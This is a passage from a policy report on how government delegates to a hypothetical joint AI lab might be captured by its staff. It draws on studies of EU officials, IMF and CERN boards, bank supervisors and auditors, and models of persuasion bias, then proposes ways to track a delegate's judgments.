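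In 2011 researchers sent a questionnaire to all 1,098 national experts then working for the European Commission, and roughly 400 replied. *National officials working for the Commission display a surprising amount of independence* (Trondal, Murdoch and Geys, 2015) reports that the experts were more attached to the Commission than their incentives would suggest, particularly if they felt that it treated them like its permanent staff. It concludes that they were likely to be fairly independent of their governments.

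Only a minority chose to reply, and officials working at the Commission know they are supposed to be independent. The experts also differed by country of origin, much as Beyers's officials did. In *Representative bureaucracy and seconded national government officials in the European Commission*, Murdoch, Trondal and Geys (2016) found that experts from countries that prefer to keep powers national were more likely to see themselves as representing their home government.

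Still, working at the Commission seems to have had some effect of its own. Trondal (2007) attributed part of the experts' European outlook to their experience there. Trondal, van den Berg and Suvarierol (2008), in *The compound machinery of government*, compared current experts with those who had gone home. They concluded that the Commission's influence depended on circumstances, such as how it organised its departments, and that hardly any of it lasted after the experts left.

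This could reassure a government, because its official comes back much as she was. But people don't forget facts when they change jobs, so if her outlook faded after she returned, much of it was probably a way of fitting in, and the reports she wrote during the posting would have reflected that outlook. It is also possible that she had learned something true and her ministry talked her out of it, since returning officials have to fit in at home too.

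### Career officials at the Commission

The European Commission's permanent officials are a useful extreme case, although they aren't delegates and staff rules forbid them to take instructions from any government. The Commission hires them to serve the European interest, and many spend their whole careers there. If working there doesn't shift their loyalties toward Europe, shorter contact should shift delegates' loyalties even less.

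*Several Roads Lead to International Norms, but Few Via International Socialization* (Hooghe, 2005) surveyed the most senior of them twice, with answers from 105 of 204 people in 1996 and 93 of 230 in 2002. It placed each respondent on a seven-point scale by whether they thought the member states or the European institutions should be at the centre of the Union.

These officials were more pro-European than the public or national elites, but Hooghe found little sign that the Commission had made them so. Each additional year of service went with a rise of 0.014 points in support for European power, which is too small to distinguish from zero. At that rate, a neutral official would need 71 years to become a mild supporter. The best predictor was whether the official came from a federal country. With other factors held at their averages, officials from the most centralised countries scored about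 3.8, and those from the most federal ones about 5.7. People who grew up in a federal country such as Germany, where the states share power with Berlin, apparently find it natural to share some with Brussels.

Scores rose faster among the 78 officials who had joined before they were 30. At 0.077 points a year, they would need only about 13 years to make the same move. Hooghe attributes this to young recruits having less earlier experience to compete with the new. Contrary to her expectation, newcomers of any age did not change fastest. Several recent arrivals told her they spent their first months trying to work out how the place functioned.

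Hooghe considered whether the Commission attracts or selects people who already agree with it. About a quarter of those she interviewed gave European ideals as a reason for joining, while 39 per cent mentioned their careers. Jacques Delors, the Commission's president from 1985 to 1995, tried to put supporters of integration in key posts, but his recruits were not significantly more pro-European than the others.

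She also found that the best explanation for officials' opinions depended on the subject. Their backgrounds explained their views on the broad distribution of power in Europe better than their interests did. Their own chances of promotion generally counted for more in their views on whether the Commission should promote people by merit or by national quota. A delegate might well be open-minded about the lab's research but have views on its hiring policy that are predictable from their career interests.

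Hooghe's method has the same weakness as Beyers's. She compared people who had served for different lengths of time, and these people may have differed from the start. Officials who joined in the 1960s, with the war still in mind, could have been keener on Europe from their first day. Officials who lost their enthusiasm may have left before she could survey them.

*Do International Institutions Matter?* (Murdoch, Kassim and colleagues, 2018) gets round part of this problem by identifying people who answered two surveys six years apart. Researchers had surveyed the Commission's administrators anonymously in 2008 and again in 2014, recording details such as age, nationality, education, department and year of entry. Murdoch and colleagues paired answers that agreed on all of these details, and found 165 people who had almost certainly replied both times.

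Most of them had barely changed their views. On a five-point scale of support for European over national power, the scores of officials in departments that had stayed intact rose by an average of 0.16. Between the surveys, the Commission had split up or reorganised several departments without much consultation, and scores there fell by about the same amount. Neither change is statistically significant by the usual standard, but the difference between them is. Murdoch and colleagues take this as evidence that the institution shapes opinions, and that the effect depends on a stable group of colleagues.

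That reading is plausible, but there is a simpler one. People whose department the leadership had just broken up may have been annoyed, and so less inclined to agree that the leadership should become the government of Europe. The reversal was also strongest among women, and the sample included only about 40 of them. The study is good evidence that the opinions of established officials change slowly. Its participants had already served at the Commission for more than ten years on average, so it does not show how quickly opinions might change in an official's first months there.

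These studies give governments some reason to worry less about contact alone. In every group, what people brought with them mattered a lot, and in most groups it mattered more than the influence of Brussels. But delegates to an AI lab may be less steady, because the surveys all measured political loyalties, which people begin to form at school and which their own newspapers and parties keep reinforcing. Hardly anyone grows up with a view on how many weeks of testing a large training run needs. Norvia's evaluations officer had one when she arrived, but she had formed it recently, few people at home shared it, and the people she lived among argued against it every week. Hooghe's result for young recruits, who also had little prior experience to set against the new one, may be a better guide to her case than the result for everyone else.

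### Executive directors at the IMF and the World Bank

Coreper's members work from their own countries' representations. The IMF's board, by contrast, has 25 executive directors who work at the Fund's headquarters in Washington and draw their salaries from the institution they oversee. The largest shareholders each have their own director, and the other countries share directors in groups. The World Bank's board is organized the same way.

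A director speaks for the country or countries that chose her, but she is also an official of the institution, with a duty to all its members. Governments have never quite settled which role should prevail, and in practice it depends on the country. The American director votes as the Treasury instructs, and Congress has written many of these instructions into law. A director who represents twenty African states cannot get instructions from all of them in a week, and they cannot dismiss her before her two-year term ends. Like the Belgians in the working groups, she has a lot of freedom and little help from home.

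John Maynard Keynes, who represented Britain at the International Monetary Fund's first meeting in 1946, proposed that its directors be part-time. They would keep senior jobs at home and travel to Washington when necessary, so that they stayed in touch with their governments. The Americans insisted on a full-time resident board and got it.

In 2008 the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office examined how well the Fund's executive board governed. It found that the directors spent much of their time on day-to-day business and too little on supervising the managers. The managing director chairs the board and also runs the staff whose proposals it considers, and the board had no proper procedure for judging the managing director's performance. Directors relied heavily on papers the staff had written and had only small offices of their own to check them.

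The evaluators were also concerned that directors and their advisers could go on to jobs on the Fund's staff, which meant that some of them were overseeing people who might soon decide whether to hire them. This could lead to material capture, and the board's reliance on staff papers could lead to informational capture. The evaluators did not measure whether directors had come to think like the staff, and these two weaknesses would make that hard to tell.

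The board almost never rejects a loan that the managers propose, as critics often mention. But a powerful board would have the same record as an obedient one, because managers usually sound out the big shareholders in advance and don't bring forward a loan that would fail. This suggests that the real influence lies in those earlier conversations. Directors from small countries have less part in them, and the formal meeting gives them little chance to change the result.

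### The two delegates to the CERN Council

CERN's work comes closest to that of a joint AI lab. Governments own it, it builds very expensive machines, and only specialists can judge its plans. Each member state has one vote on its Council but may send two delegates, by custom a government official and a scientist. The scientist can tell whether the staff's technical claims make sense, and the official knows what the treasury will pay.

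Pairing a scientific delegate with a government official, as CERN does, is a sensible way to make up for officials' lack of technical knowledge, but it works less well against capture. The scientific delegate is usually a physicist whose colleagues and students use CERN's machines. She can catch the staff in a mistake about magnets, but she is less likely to ask whether her country should spend the money on something other than particle physics, and the official may not feel able to argue with her.

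John Krige, Dominique Pestre and other historians who worked through CERN's archives describe Council delegates who went home and pressed their own ministries for the money the laboratory wanted. These delegates may have served their countries well, even if they were traitors by the standard of the German joke. CERN's first large accelerator worked soon after it was finished in 1959, and it gave European physicists who might have left for America a reason to stay. A government that joins a laboratory also needs someone who can explain at home why its contribution has risen.

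The advocates did not always win. In 1968 the British government declined to help pay for CERN's next big accelerator, although the Science Research Council, which managed Britain's membership, wanted to take part. Britain joined at the end of 1970, after CERN found a cheaper way to build the machine beside its existing site, and the earlier refusal probably helped the project.

Britain could refuse the project because the argument was about money, and a treasury can judge whether a project is too expensive without a physicist's help. If CERN's delegates were too fond of the laboratory, others could see the resulting costs in the budget. A delegate who is too fond of an AI lab may underestimate a danger, which would not appear in the budget.

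### The Mediterranean scientists

The concern so far has been that delegates adopt ideas from the people around them. Some scholars of international relations see this as one of the better outcomes, because governments that start with incompatible views can't cooperate until somebody changes their mind.

The political scientist Peter Haas made the case with a study of the Mediterranean, published in 1989 and later expanded into a book. In the early 1970s the sea was badly polluted, and the countries around it, which included Greece and Turkey, and Israel and several of its Arab neighbours, seemed unlikely to cooperate. Poorer states suspected that pollution control was a way for rich countries to keep them from industrialising, and Algeria's president was openly hostile to it. Sixteen of these states still adopted a joint action plan in 1975, under the guidance of the United Nations Environment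 Programme (UNEP). The first treaties covered dumping from ships and oil spills. In 1980 the states agreed to limit pollution from the land, which meant interfering with their own factories and sewers.

Haas credits this to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of experts who share an understanding of what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a commitment to a kind of policy. Here it was mainly marine scientists and ecologists at UNEP and in the national governments. Governments had been thinking mostly about oil, and the scientists persuaded them that pollution from rivers, farms and towns mattered as well.

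Officials who did not understand the chemistry turned to these experts for advice, and several governments put the experts in charge of new environmental agencies. Haas found that the countries where the experts were best established supported the plan most strongly and did the most to carry it out. Algeria and Egypt, which had been reluctant, became supporters after such experts gained influence there.

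A hostile observer could describe the same events as capture, in which a group of like-minded professionals who met regularly and had a common programme took over part of the policy of a dozen states. The result looks more like justified learning because UNEP gave the poorer countries equipment and training, so their own laboratories could measure the pollution on their own coasts. An Egyptian official who came to agree with a French ecologist did not have to rely on the ecologist's word. Delegates to a joint lab would instead be converging on results from a single laboratory.

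Haas's account of cause and effect is open to question, because governments may have appointed ecologists after already deciding to take pollution seriously, perhaps for the sake of tourism. The experts would then be more a sign of the change than its cause. The same problem arises with officials who were already pro-European when they applied to work in Brussels. The treaties are also an imperfect measure of success, since many coastal towns went on discharging untreated sewage for years. But Algeria's change of position is hard to explain unless someone in its government learned something.

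### Chinese diplomats in security forums

Alastair Iain Johnston, a Harvard political scientist, studied a harder case in a 2008 book on China's part in international security institutions between 1980 and 2000. Governments expect their diplomats to concede nothing on security, whereas evidence can settle a good deal on a technical subject like pollution. Chinese officials of the time were also deeply suspicious of multilateral talks.

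His main example of changed minds is the ASEAN Regional Forum, which has brought together the countries of Southeast Asia and outside powers such as China, Japan and the United States since 1994. Chinese officials at first feared that the others would use it to gang up on China. The forum decides by consensus and cannot reward or punish anyone, so it could not bribe or force China to cooperate. Within a few years, however, the small group of Chinese foreign ministry officials who dealt with the forum were defending it at home. They had begun to use the idea of common security, that a state cannot make itself safe by making its neighbours feel threatened. In 1997 China and the Philippines co-chaired a meeting in Beijing on measures to build confidence between armed forces.

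Johnston considered whether China had calculated that the forum was harmless, or wanted to look cooperative. He thought concern for reputation explained other decisions, including China's signature of the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, but he concluded that the officials involved in the forum had been persuaded. The change was greatest among the people who attended, and China was growing stronger at the time, which gave it less reason to accommodate others.

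Some of his evidence comes from interviews with the diplomats, who had reason to present themselves to an American scholar as open to argument. Their change of view also did not bind the rest of the Chinese state. The armed forces had much less contact with the forum, and in the following decades China pressed its claims in the South China Sea more forcefully, including by building artificial islands on disputed reefs. A few persuaded officials can start a discussion without determining how their government will act, which may reassure or disappoint the government that sent them.

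The Chinese diplomats adopted the other side's vocabulary but not its conclusions, so Chinese officers who made the German joke about them would have been wrong on that point. The diplomats still refused to discuss Taiwan in the forum. They also used the idea of common security against the United States, the forum's most powerful member, arguing that its military alliances in Asia were the kind of arrangement that made neighbours feel threatened. Buiter's test for capture was whether an overseer can still judge for herself, and these diplomats seem to have passed it.

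## How an overseer's judgment moves toward the staff's

The researchers who surveyed diplomats and Commission officials measured how far opinions moved but learned much less about why. A government needs to know the cause too, because a delegate who is in awe of the lab's best researcher needs different help from one who has heard a single estimate repeated by four people, or one who is too embarrassed to ask what a chart means. Economists and psychologists have described several ways an opinion can shift without new evidence. They have tested these ideas mostly on students, auditors and bank supervisors, so applying them to a lab takes some guesswork.

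### Identity, status and social ties

When Kwak blames bank supervisors' leniency on shared identity, status and social ties, he supports each of the three with experiments.

It takes very little to make people feel that they belong to a group. When experimenters sort participants at random or by some trivial preference, the participants give more money to members of their own group and punish them less. The Swiss army randomly assigned trainee officers to platoons, and the trainees trusted members of their own platoon more than they trusted other trainees. Because the assignment was random, they can't have trusted one another just because like-minded people had joined the same platoon. A resident officer who sits with the testing team may come to trust its members in a similar way.

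Participants in these experiments mostly decided what to do with money, and nobody asked them to judge a technical claim. Kwak infers that a regulator who trusts bankers more will also give more weight to what they tell her. That seems likely, but the experiments don't show how much more weight she would give.

Status has similar effects. In one experiment, researchers gave stars to randomly chosen participants, supposedly for doing well in a trivia quiz, and other players then offered the starred participants more money in a bargaining game. People also copy those they admire on subjects where the admired person has no special knowledge. Kwak cites anthropologists' work on a society where people listen more to great turtle hunters on public affairs.

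A delegate should usually defer to a leading researcher about how an AI model works. It becomes a problem when she also defers to him about how much risk the public should bear, because his technical expertise doesn't qualify him to decide that. The two questions are easy to confuse. A researcher who says that a model is safe enough to train is reporting a finding about the model and also giving his opinion of how safe is safe enough. Kwak notes that status influences people most where they find it hard to learn for themselves, and a delegate can't easily check most of what she hears at a lab.

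Social ties matter because people care what others think of them, especially others who can see what they do and will meet them again. Economists found that a supermarket cashier's speed depended on the speed of the cashiers behind her, who could watch her, but only if their shifts often overlapped with hers. A resident officer works under both conditions. If she objects to a testing plan, its designer will know, and she will sit near him for the rest of her tour.

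Even one meeting can shift an overseer's judgment slightly. In 2009 the blogger Steve Randy Waldman attended a briefing at the US Treasury, where the only material benefit was cookies. He left more sympathetic to the officials and wrote that he had been "corrupted, a little."

Some overseers have ties to the staff before they take the job. A staff member at the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw American offshore drilling, said that almost all of its inspectors in Lake Charles, Louisiana, had worked for oil companies on the same platforms they now inspected, and that some had been friends with company employees all their lives. Similarly, a qualified officer whom a government sends to an AI lab may well have studied with many of the lab's testers.

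Kwak doesn't want to cut delegates' social ties to staff, since people share more with someone they know and like. Staff who distrust a delegate will answer her questions accurately but volunteer nothing. She would be safe from social pressure, but she probably wouldn't hear over lunch that a test gave a strange result last week.

### Supervisors and auditors who identify with those they check

Veltrop and de Haan (2014), two economists at the Dutch central bank, ran the most direct test of the identity mechanism in *I just cannot get you out of my head*. They sent an anonymous questionnaire to all the financial supervisors at the central bank, which oversees the soundness of banks and insurers, and at the Netherlands' other supervisory agency, which oversees how financial firms behave. About half of the country's financial supervisors had come from the industry, and respondents had worked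 in it for an average of 4.9 years.

Supervisors rated how far they agreed with six statements measuring identification with the financial sector, for example that they usually say "we" when they talk about the sector. Those who had worked in finance for longer identified with it more, but the correlation was only 0.17, so time in finance accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in identification between supervisors.

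Veltrop and de Haan then asked each supervisor how well her boss would say she did her job. Those who identified more with the financial sector gave lower answers, though the effect was again small, with a coefficient of 0.18. Together, the two results imply that years in finance lowered a supervisor's rating by strengthening her identification with the sector. But the estimated range for this combined effect was 0.02 to 0.07, probably too small for a manager to notice.

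The measure of performance is weak. It consists of general statements, such as that the supervisor adequately completes her assigned duties, none of them about leniency. Its correlation with the formal grades supervisors reported from their yearly evaluations was only 0.17. A supervisor whose bosses shared the industry's outlook could expect good marks for leniency, so this measure would miss capture where it had spread furthest. The study also concerns what people brought from earlier jobs, so it is evidence that identification can matter, but not that contact during a posting creates it.

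Veltrop and de Haan found that supervisors who identified with the financial sector tended to perform worse, but not if they also identified strongly with their own profession. They suggest that an agency can protect its staff by cultivating pride in being a supervisor.

The remedy would be harder to apply at a joint lab. Bank supervision is an established profession with its own exams, agencies and career ladders, and its members can see themselves as bankers' opposites. Lab delegates have no such profession. The Norvian evaluations officer probably thinks of herself as an AI tester, and the people she is supposed to check probably think of themselves the same way. Professional pride might then draw her closer to them.

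Auditors are a good comparison too, because they spend weeks in a client's offices and the client pays their firm. Bamber and Iyer (2007) note in *Auditors' Identification with Their Clients and Its Effect on Auditors' Objectivity* that an American standards board had listed familiarity with the client among five threats to an auditor's independence. Yet an auditor who isn't familiar with a client can't understand its accounts. They surveyed practising auditors and found that those who identified more with a client were more willing to accept the client's preferred accounting treatment. More experienced auditors, and those who identified more with their profession, were less willing.

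Jan Svanberg, Peter Öhman and Presha Neidermeyer (2017) surveyed 198 auditors in Sweden about whether their clients had transformational leaders, meaning leaders who inspire people with a vision. Auditors who saw the client's leadership in this way were less objective, and identification with the client explained only part of the difference. An auditor can apparently be swayed by an impressive chief executive without identifying with the company. Heads of AI labs often have a vision to offer, and a delegate who hears it every month could be swayed in the same way.

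Both surveys, like the Dutch one, compare different people at a single moment, so an auditor may have identified with a client because she already agreed with its accounting. Experiments help because they can create the identification. Steven Salterio, an accounting professor at Queen's University in Canada, told its Smith School of Business that his team could do this with no money at stake. "I've never met an auditor who wants to be bribed," he said, but he has met many who identify with client management. The experiment also counts against proposals to treat clients' satisfaction as a sign of a good audit. A government that asked the AI lab's director how well its delegate was doing would make the same mistake.

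Bauer, in *The Effects of Situated Client Identity and Professional Identity Salience*, argues that a strong professional identity protects an auditor only if she has it in mind when she makes a decision. Kwak reports an experiment that supports this, in which Asian-American women performed differently on a maths test depending on whether researchers had subtly reminded them of their ethnicity or their sex. Replications had mixed results, so a single reminder before a council vote probably won't do much. Regular work with other overseers seems more likely to help, since it would keep a delegate aware of her role without reminders.

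### The staff's words and measures

A delegate can keep her distance from the staff and still think in their terms. The way a choice is described affects what people choose, even when the facts are the same and the people choosing are experts. In 1982 the physician Barbara McNeil, the psychologist Amos Tversky and two colleagues asked doctors to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Of the doctors told that 90 per cent of patients survive the first month after surgery, 84 per cent preferred surgery. Of those told that 10 per cent die in the first month, half did.

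The doctors saw one description for a few minutes, but Carol Cohn, an American scholar, spent a year among nuclear strategists and described its effect on her in a 1987 article. She went as a critic and learned their vocabulary because they treated her as ignorant or naive when she spoke ordinary English. As she became fluent, she noticed that she was less afraid of nuclear war and could no longer express some of her beliefs. The vocabulary described weapons and their effects on other weapons. It had a term for strategic stability but no good word for peace, and anyone who asked about the people who would be bombed seemed to be changing the subject.

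Cohn is only one witness, and she had her opinions before she arrived. She went home and published a sharp critique, so the language had not changed her mind for good. But a delegate has to write reports while still inside the lab. Cohn's account also explains why a government can't solve the problem by telling delegates to avoid jargon. The staff dismiss people who avoid it, sometimes with reason, since an officer who doesn't know the terms can't ask a precise question.

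At a lab, the staff also choose the measures. Norvia's testing team could support its proposal to cut testing from six weeks to two by showing that, for the last five models, weeks three to six revealed no dangerous ability that the first two weeks had missed. The officer should take this evidence seriously. But if the later weeks would catch such an ability in one model out of ten, five clean results in a row would still happen 59 per cent of the time. The team would need 29 clean results in a row for the chance of such a run to fall below 5 per cent.

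A good statistician would spot this, but she would be less likely to notice that the team has already defined the question as whether the later tests find anything the earlier ones miss. When the officer arrived, she may have wanted to know what all six weeks of tests miss, or who decided which abilities count as dangerous. The team has no chart on either question, and after a year of meetings about charts she may have stopped asking.

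Bank supervisors who had accepted the banks' own risk models could dispute the numbers in a bank's model, but seldom whether that kind of model could predict a crisis at all.

People also argue over how to record a finding. Carmen Segarra, the examiner whom the New York Fed dismissed, secretly recorded a supervisor pressing her to change her view that Goldman Sachs had no company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on business and politics, the supervisor asked, "Why do you have to say there's no policy?" Segarra's job was to report that finding. If she had accepted softer wording, officials higher up would have read that the policy needed improvement, without knowing that she had found none. A delegate's government depends just as much on how she words her findings.

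### Hearing one opinion many times

A delegate can also go wrong without deferring to anybody. Suppose Norvia's evaluations officer puts the chance of a serious accident at the lab within a year at 10 per cent. Her odds, the chance of an accident against the chance of none, are then 1 to 9. The testing team gives her a safety assessment with reassuring results, and she judges such results three times as likely before a safe year as before an accident. By Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, she should divide the odds by three, which gives 1 to 27, or a probability of 3.6 per cent.

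Over the next month she hears the same conclusion from the team's leader, two of its engineers and the lab's head of safety. All four are repeating the one assessment. If she treats them as four independent assessments, she will divide the odds by three four times, or by 81 in total. Even though she has been open-minded and everyone she spoke to was honest, she will arrive at odds of 1 to 729, a probability of 0.14 per cent, which is about 26 times lower than the evidence justifies.

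Colleagues' opinions are usually neither fully independent nor purely repeated. If the four had each studied the test results, but their errors had been correlated at 0.5, their agreement would be worth about 1.6 independent assessments on standard statistical assumptions. That would justify an estimate of 1.9 per cent. To work this out, the officer would need to know what each colleague had read before forming an opinion, which people seldom mention. If an AI assistant summarises the lab's documents for her, she could also easily count its summary as a fifth opinion, even though it isn't independent.

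The same mistake can make people too worried. If the assessment had been alarming and tripled the odds, hearing it once would justify an estimate of 25 per cent, but counting it four times would give 90 per cent. Officials in the capital who read about one leaked memo in four newspapers could panic in this way, while their delegate, who has seen the memo, is right to stay calm.

In a 2003 paper, the economists Peter DeMarzo, Dimitri Vayanos and Jeffrey Zwiebel used the term persuasion bias for the mistake of treating repeated information as new. In their model, each person starts with a rough estimate of some unknown quantity. In every round of conversation, she hears the current opinions of the people she listens to and moves to a weighted average of those opinions and her own. The weights reflect how accurate she thought each person was at the start. This is sensible in the first round.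 From the second round on, the opinions already reflect what people heard in earlier rounds, but she keeps averaging them as if they were new.

Suppose the officer starts at 10 per cent and three members of the testing team each start at 2 per cent. In each conversation she averages the four estimates, while the team's members listen only to one another. After the first conversation she is at 4 per cent, which is the best estimate if the four opinions were independent and equally good. Next month she asks again, hears 2 per cent three more times, and moves to 2.5 per cent. After a third conversation she is at 2.1 per cent. Nobody has learned anything since the first conversation, but if she keeps asking she will end up at the team's number, however good her own estimate was.

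If the team also listened to her, with each member giving her opinion a weight of one tenth, the whole group would instead settle at about 2.9 per cent. In general, a person's influence on the final opinion depends on how much she knows, how many people listen to her and how influential those people are. One resident officer among 800 staff will have little influence by this measure even if she is the best tester in the building.

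DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel also showed that disagreements on separate subjects tend to line up over time. Differences of opinion shrink with every round of conversation, but some shrink more slowly than others, and which ones last depends on who listens to whom, whatever the subject. After enough rounds, people who disagree about testing also disagree about computing budgets and security, with the same people on each side. If the delegates of the lab's twelve governments split into a trusting camp and a sceptical camp on every question, the governments might mistake the split for a healthy range of independent views when it had come largely from who talks to whom.

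Experiments suggest that many people make this mistake. In a study published in 2019, the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann gave participants four computer-generated reports about an unknown number, three of which already incorporated the first. Participants had enough information to separate the reports, but many took them at face value. Others corrected for the overlap, and the mistake became less common when the researchers drew attention to the common source.

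In another experiment, Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri had small groups in Indian villages and at a Mexican university guess a hidden fact and see one another's guesses. They estimated that about nine in ten of the villagers, but only half of the students, followed their neighbours' guesses without considering what those were based on.

A trained delegate would probably do better than either group if she knew that several reports had the same source. At a lab she usually wouldn't know, and the persuasion could be spread over a year of conversations, few of which would seem like evidence at the time.

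### Not admitting that one doesn't understand

So far the delegate has sincerely believed what she reports. In *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (2013), the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Isabel Schnabel instead describe a regulator who approves something because he would be ashamed to admit that he couldn't follow the argument for it. They took the idea from the German economist Martin Hellwig, who thought that supervisors had been so impressed by the banks' new risk models that they forgot the banks' interests differed from the public's.

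Hakenes and Schnabel's model has one bank and one regulator. The bank is either good or bad, and only the bank knows which. The regulator wants to impose stricter rules on a bad bank and to leave a good one alone. The bank looks for an argument to talk him out of stricter rules, which the model represents as drawing balls from an urn. Green balls are arguments against regulation and red balls are arguments for it. In their numerical example, 80 per cent of a good bank's balls are green, but only 20 per cent of a bad bank's. The bank pays a small cost for every draw, throws back the red balls, and shows the regulator one green ball.

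The regulator knows that the bank has hidden the red balls, so a green one is weak evidence that the bank is good. In the example, he starts with a 50 per cent belief that it is good and will drop the stricter rules only if that rises to 60 per cent. Escaping regulation is worth twenty times the average cost of a draw. If he accepted any green ball, nearly every good bank would therefore keep drawing until it found one, but so would about 94 per cent of bad banks. Seeing a green ball would then raise his belief to less than 52 per cent.

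The regulator can do better by insisting on complicated arguments. Each argument has a complexity between 0 and 1, and the bank can use only those up to its own ability, 0.7 in the example. If the regulator refuses any argument below 0.432, usable arguments become rarer and the search more expensive, especially for bad banks, which must draw four times as many arguments on average as good ones. About 99 per cent of good banks still find an acceptable argument, but so do 66 per cent of bad ones, even when the regulator is fully competent. That difference is just enough to raise his belief that the bank is good to 60 per cent.

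Hakenes and Schnabel then add a regulator who can't understand everything the bank can. His future salary depends on how able other people think he is, so he accepts arguments he can't follow rather than admit that he doesn't understand them.

The problem grows with the bank's ability. In their formula, the minimum complexity of an acceptable argument stays a fixed distance below the bank's ability, so if that ability rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the minimum rises from 0.432 to 0.632. A regulator with an ability of 0.5 could follow about a quarter of the acceptable arguments before the change and none after it. The able regulator's high standard protects the public when he applies it, but it leads his weaker colleague to approve arguments he can't follow.

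Hakenes and Schnabel don't test this theory with data. It also assumes that the bank knows the truth about itself and argues in its own interest, whereas the staff of a joint lab may not know whether their model is dangerous and may honestly want to find out. A regulator who only outwardly agrees hasn't been captured in Buiter's sense, because he still has doubts. But he may soon lose them, since, as Kwak notes, people tend to adopt beliefs that fit what they do.

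A delegate could be under more pressure than a bank regulator. Norvia chose its evaluations officer because it thought she understood AI testing, and she is the only person the three officials at home can ask. If she reports that she couldn't follow the staff's paper, they may wonder why they sent her. The officials are worse off, because they can't follow her reports and none of them wants to say so in front of the other two. A recommendation could pass through the officer, the officials and the council without anyone understanding it.

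Hakenes and Schnabel list three possible responses. Regulators can use simpler rules, governments can close the gap in ability and pay between regulators and bankers, and they can protect the careers of regulators who admit ignorance. A fixed six weeks of testing is an example of the first. It is crude, like the old rule on mortgage risk, and it will sometimes waste four weeks. But a council delegate with no technical training can tell whether the lab has obeyed it, which she couldn't do if the staff replaced it with a rule that testing should last as long as their analysis shows to be useful.

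### What researchers have found about AI policy

Nearly all of this evidence comes from finance, accounting and laboratory games. Researchers have only recently begun to look for capture in AI policy, and they have studied relations between private companies and governments because there are hardly any joint labs to study.

The first substantial study was *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, which Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell, Nick Gabrieli and Chinmay Deshpande published in 2024. They interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy about how the industry influences it. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems policymakers consider. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten the industry's influence over academic research, nine its control of information, and seven cultural capture through status.

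These numbers reflect what came up in conversation, so they probably understate any influence that policymakers don't notice in themselves. Still, the experts mentioned agenda-setting most. It is the closest of these channels to the framing problem, because officials can keep an open mind about every question and still let somebody else choose the questions.

Some scholars fear information capture in a narrower sense than Buiter's, in which companies overwhelm regulators with more technical material than they can digest. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) partly tested this fear in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, which examined 2,664 public comments on 40 American AI policy proposals and requests for information. They used language models to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared these sources across kinds of commenter.

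Companies cited fewer sources than any other group except private individuals. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations had between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations as comments from companies. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as companies did. When companies cited their own research, 64 per cent of the citations were to preprints, which had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

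A count of citations can't show how much a regulator learned from a comment or whom she believed. Tran and colleagues also note that AI companies have large advantages outside the comment process, in lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. A regulator who reads a company's claim in a public comment file can find a university's objection in the same file, but a resident officer at a joint lab hears most claims in meetings and corridors, where nobody files an objection. Gary Gensler, who chaired the American derivatives regulator after the financial crisis, estimated that large institutions or corporations accounted for more than 90 per cent of 475 meetings there. At a lab, the staff's share of a resident officer's meetings would be even higher.

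Kwak told ProMarket that he thought cultural capture was most likely in very technical industries that people see as good or as the future, and that technology was one of them. He added that capture is limited because technology companies often have powerful opponents, such as the telecom companies that fought them over rules for internet traffic, and regulators hear both sides. A joint lab might have fewer opponents than a company, because the governments that would normally question its claims own it. Other companies might be willing to criticise it, but they couldn't see inside it.

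People who write about AI policy often add that the speed and secrecy of AI development make capture more likely. They argue that, because of the speed, an overseer's knowledge goes out of date before she can use it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) gives the example of laws and proposals that identified the most advanced AI models by fixed thresholds, such as the computing power used to train them. Developers then introduced reasoning models, which gain much of their ability in a later stage of training, and many of the thresholds would have missed them. An officer who arrived at the lab knowing the old measures well would have had to learn the new ones from the staff.

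But speed can also help an overseer. The housing boom lasted for years before the banks' models proved wrong, and supervisors had little chance to find out earlier. A lab that trains several models a year makes several sets of predictions a year, and an officer who writes them down can soon see how good they are. The staff should lose some of their status if they keep being wrong, but if they keep being right, her growing trust in them is justified. Much depends on whether the predicted events happen often enough to check, and serious accidents will hopefully be too rare for that.

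Secrecy makes it harder for delegates to judge the staff's claims independently. It removes the outside opinions that would show them which claims are controversial, and the people they can still consult are more likely to be repeating one another. This problem would be milder in a lab that published most of its work, as EFAI intends, than in one built on the Biosafety Level 4 model, where it would be severe. Delegates to the second kind of lab might not be allowed to describe a puzzling result to a professor at home who could explain it.

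No study has measured whether overseers of faster or more secretive projects drift further than others. The reasoning for expecting this is sound enough to justify simple precautions, such as keeping a record of the staff's predictions, but it is a weak basis for burdensome ones.

*Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), an American law professor's case against special laws for new technologies, argues that lawmakers would need scientific knowledge to regulate something like self-driving cars, and that acquiring and understanding it would risk capture. Dickinson would leave most new technology to general law, which judges apply case by case after something has gone wrong. For private companies this is at least a coherent choice, since injured people can sue. It doesn't help a government that owns part of a lab, because the government has to vote on the next training run before there is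 any injury to judge, even if its delegates don't understand the question.

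## Checking whether a delegate has been captured or has learned

Norvia's evaluations officer now agrees with the lab's staff that two weeks of testing are enough. Her agreement alone doesn't show whether they have captured her, since they may be right. If officials at home judge only by her new opinion, they will probably call it learning if they agree with it and capture if they don't.

A record of how the delegate's opinions changed would give the government more evidence, and nobody kept such a record for the bank supervisors before 2008. The government would choose a handful of judgments and have her write them down before the posting and at intervals during it. It would ask competent people at home, who never meet the lab's staff, to make the same judgments from the same documents. It would also score any forecasts once their outcomes are known, and read her reports for signs that she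 has begun to argue the staff's case. Unlike Carpenter and Moss's test for capture, none of this requires anyone to show that the staff meant to influence her. Most of these techniques come from research on forecasting, so how well they would work on overseers is partly a guess, and delegates and staff could game all of them.

### Choosing the judgments to record

Most of the council's hard votes depend on four judgments: how likely a serious accident is, when models will reach given abilities, how much delay to accept for safety, and what counts as evidence that a model is safe. Norvia has to word each question precisely enough that an answer in month eighteen means the same as one in month one.

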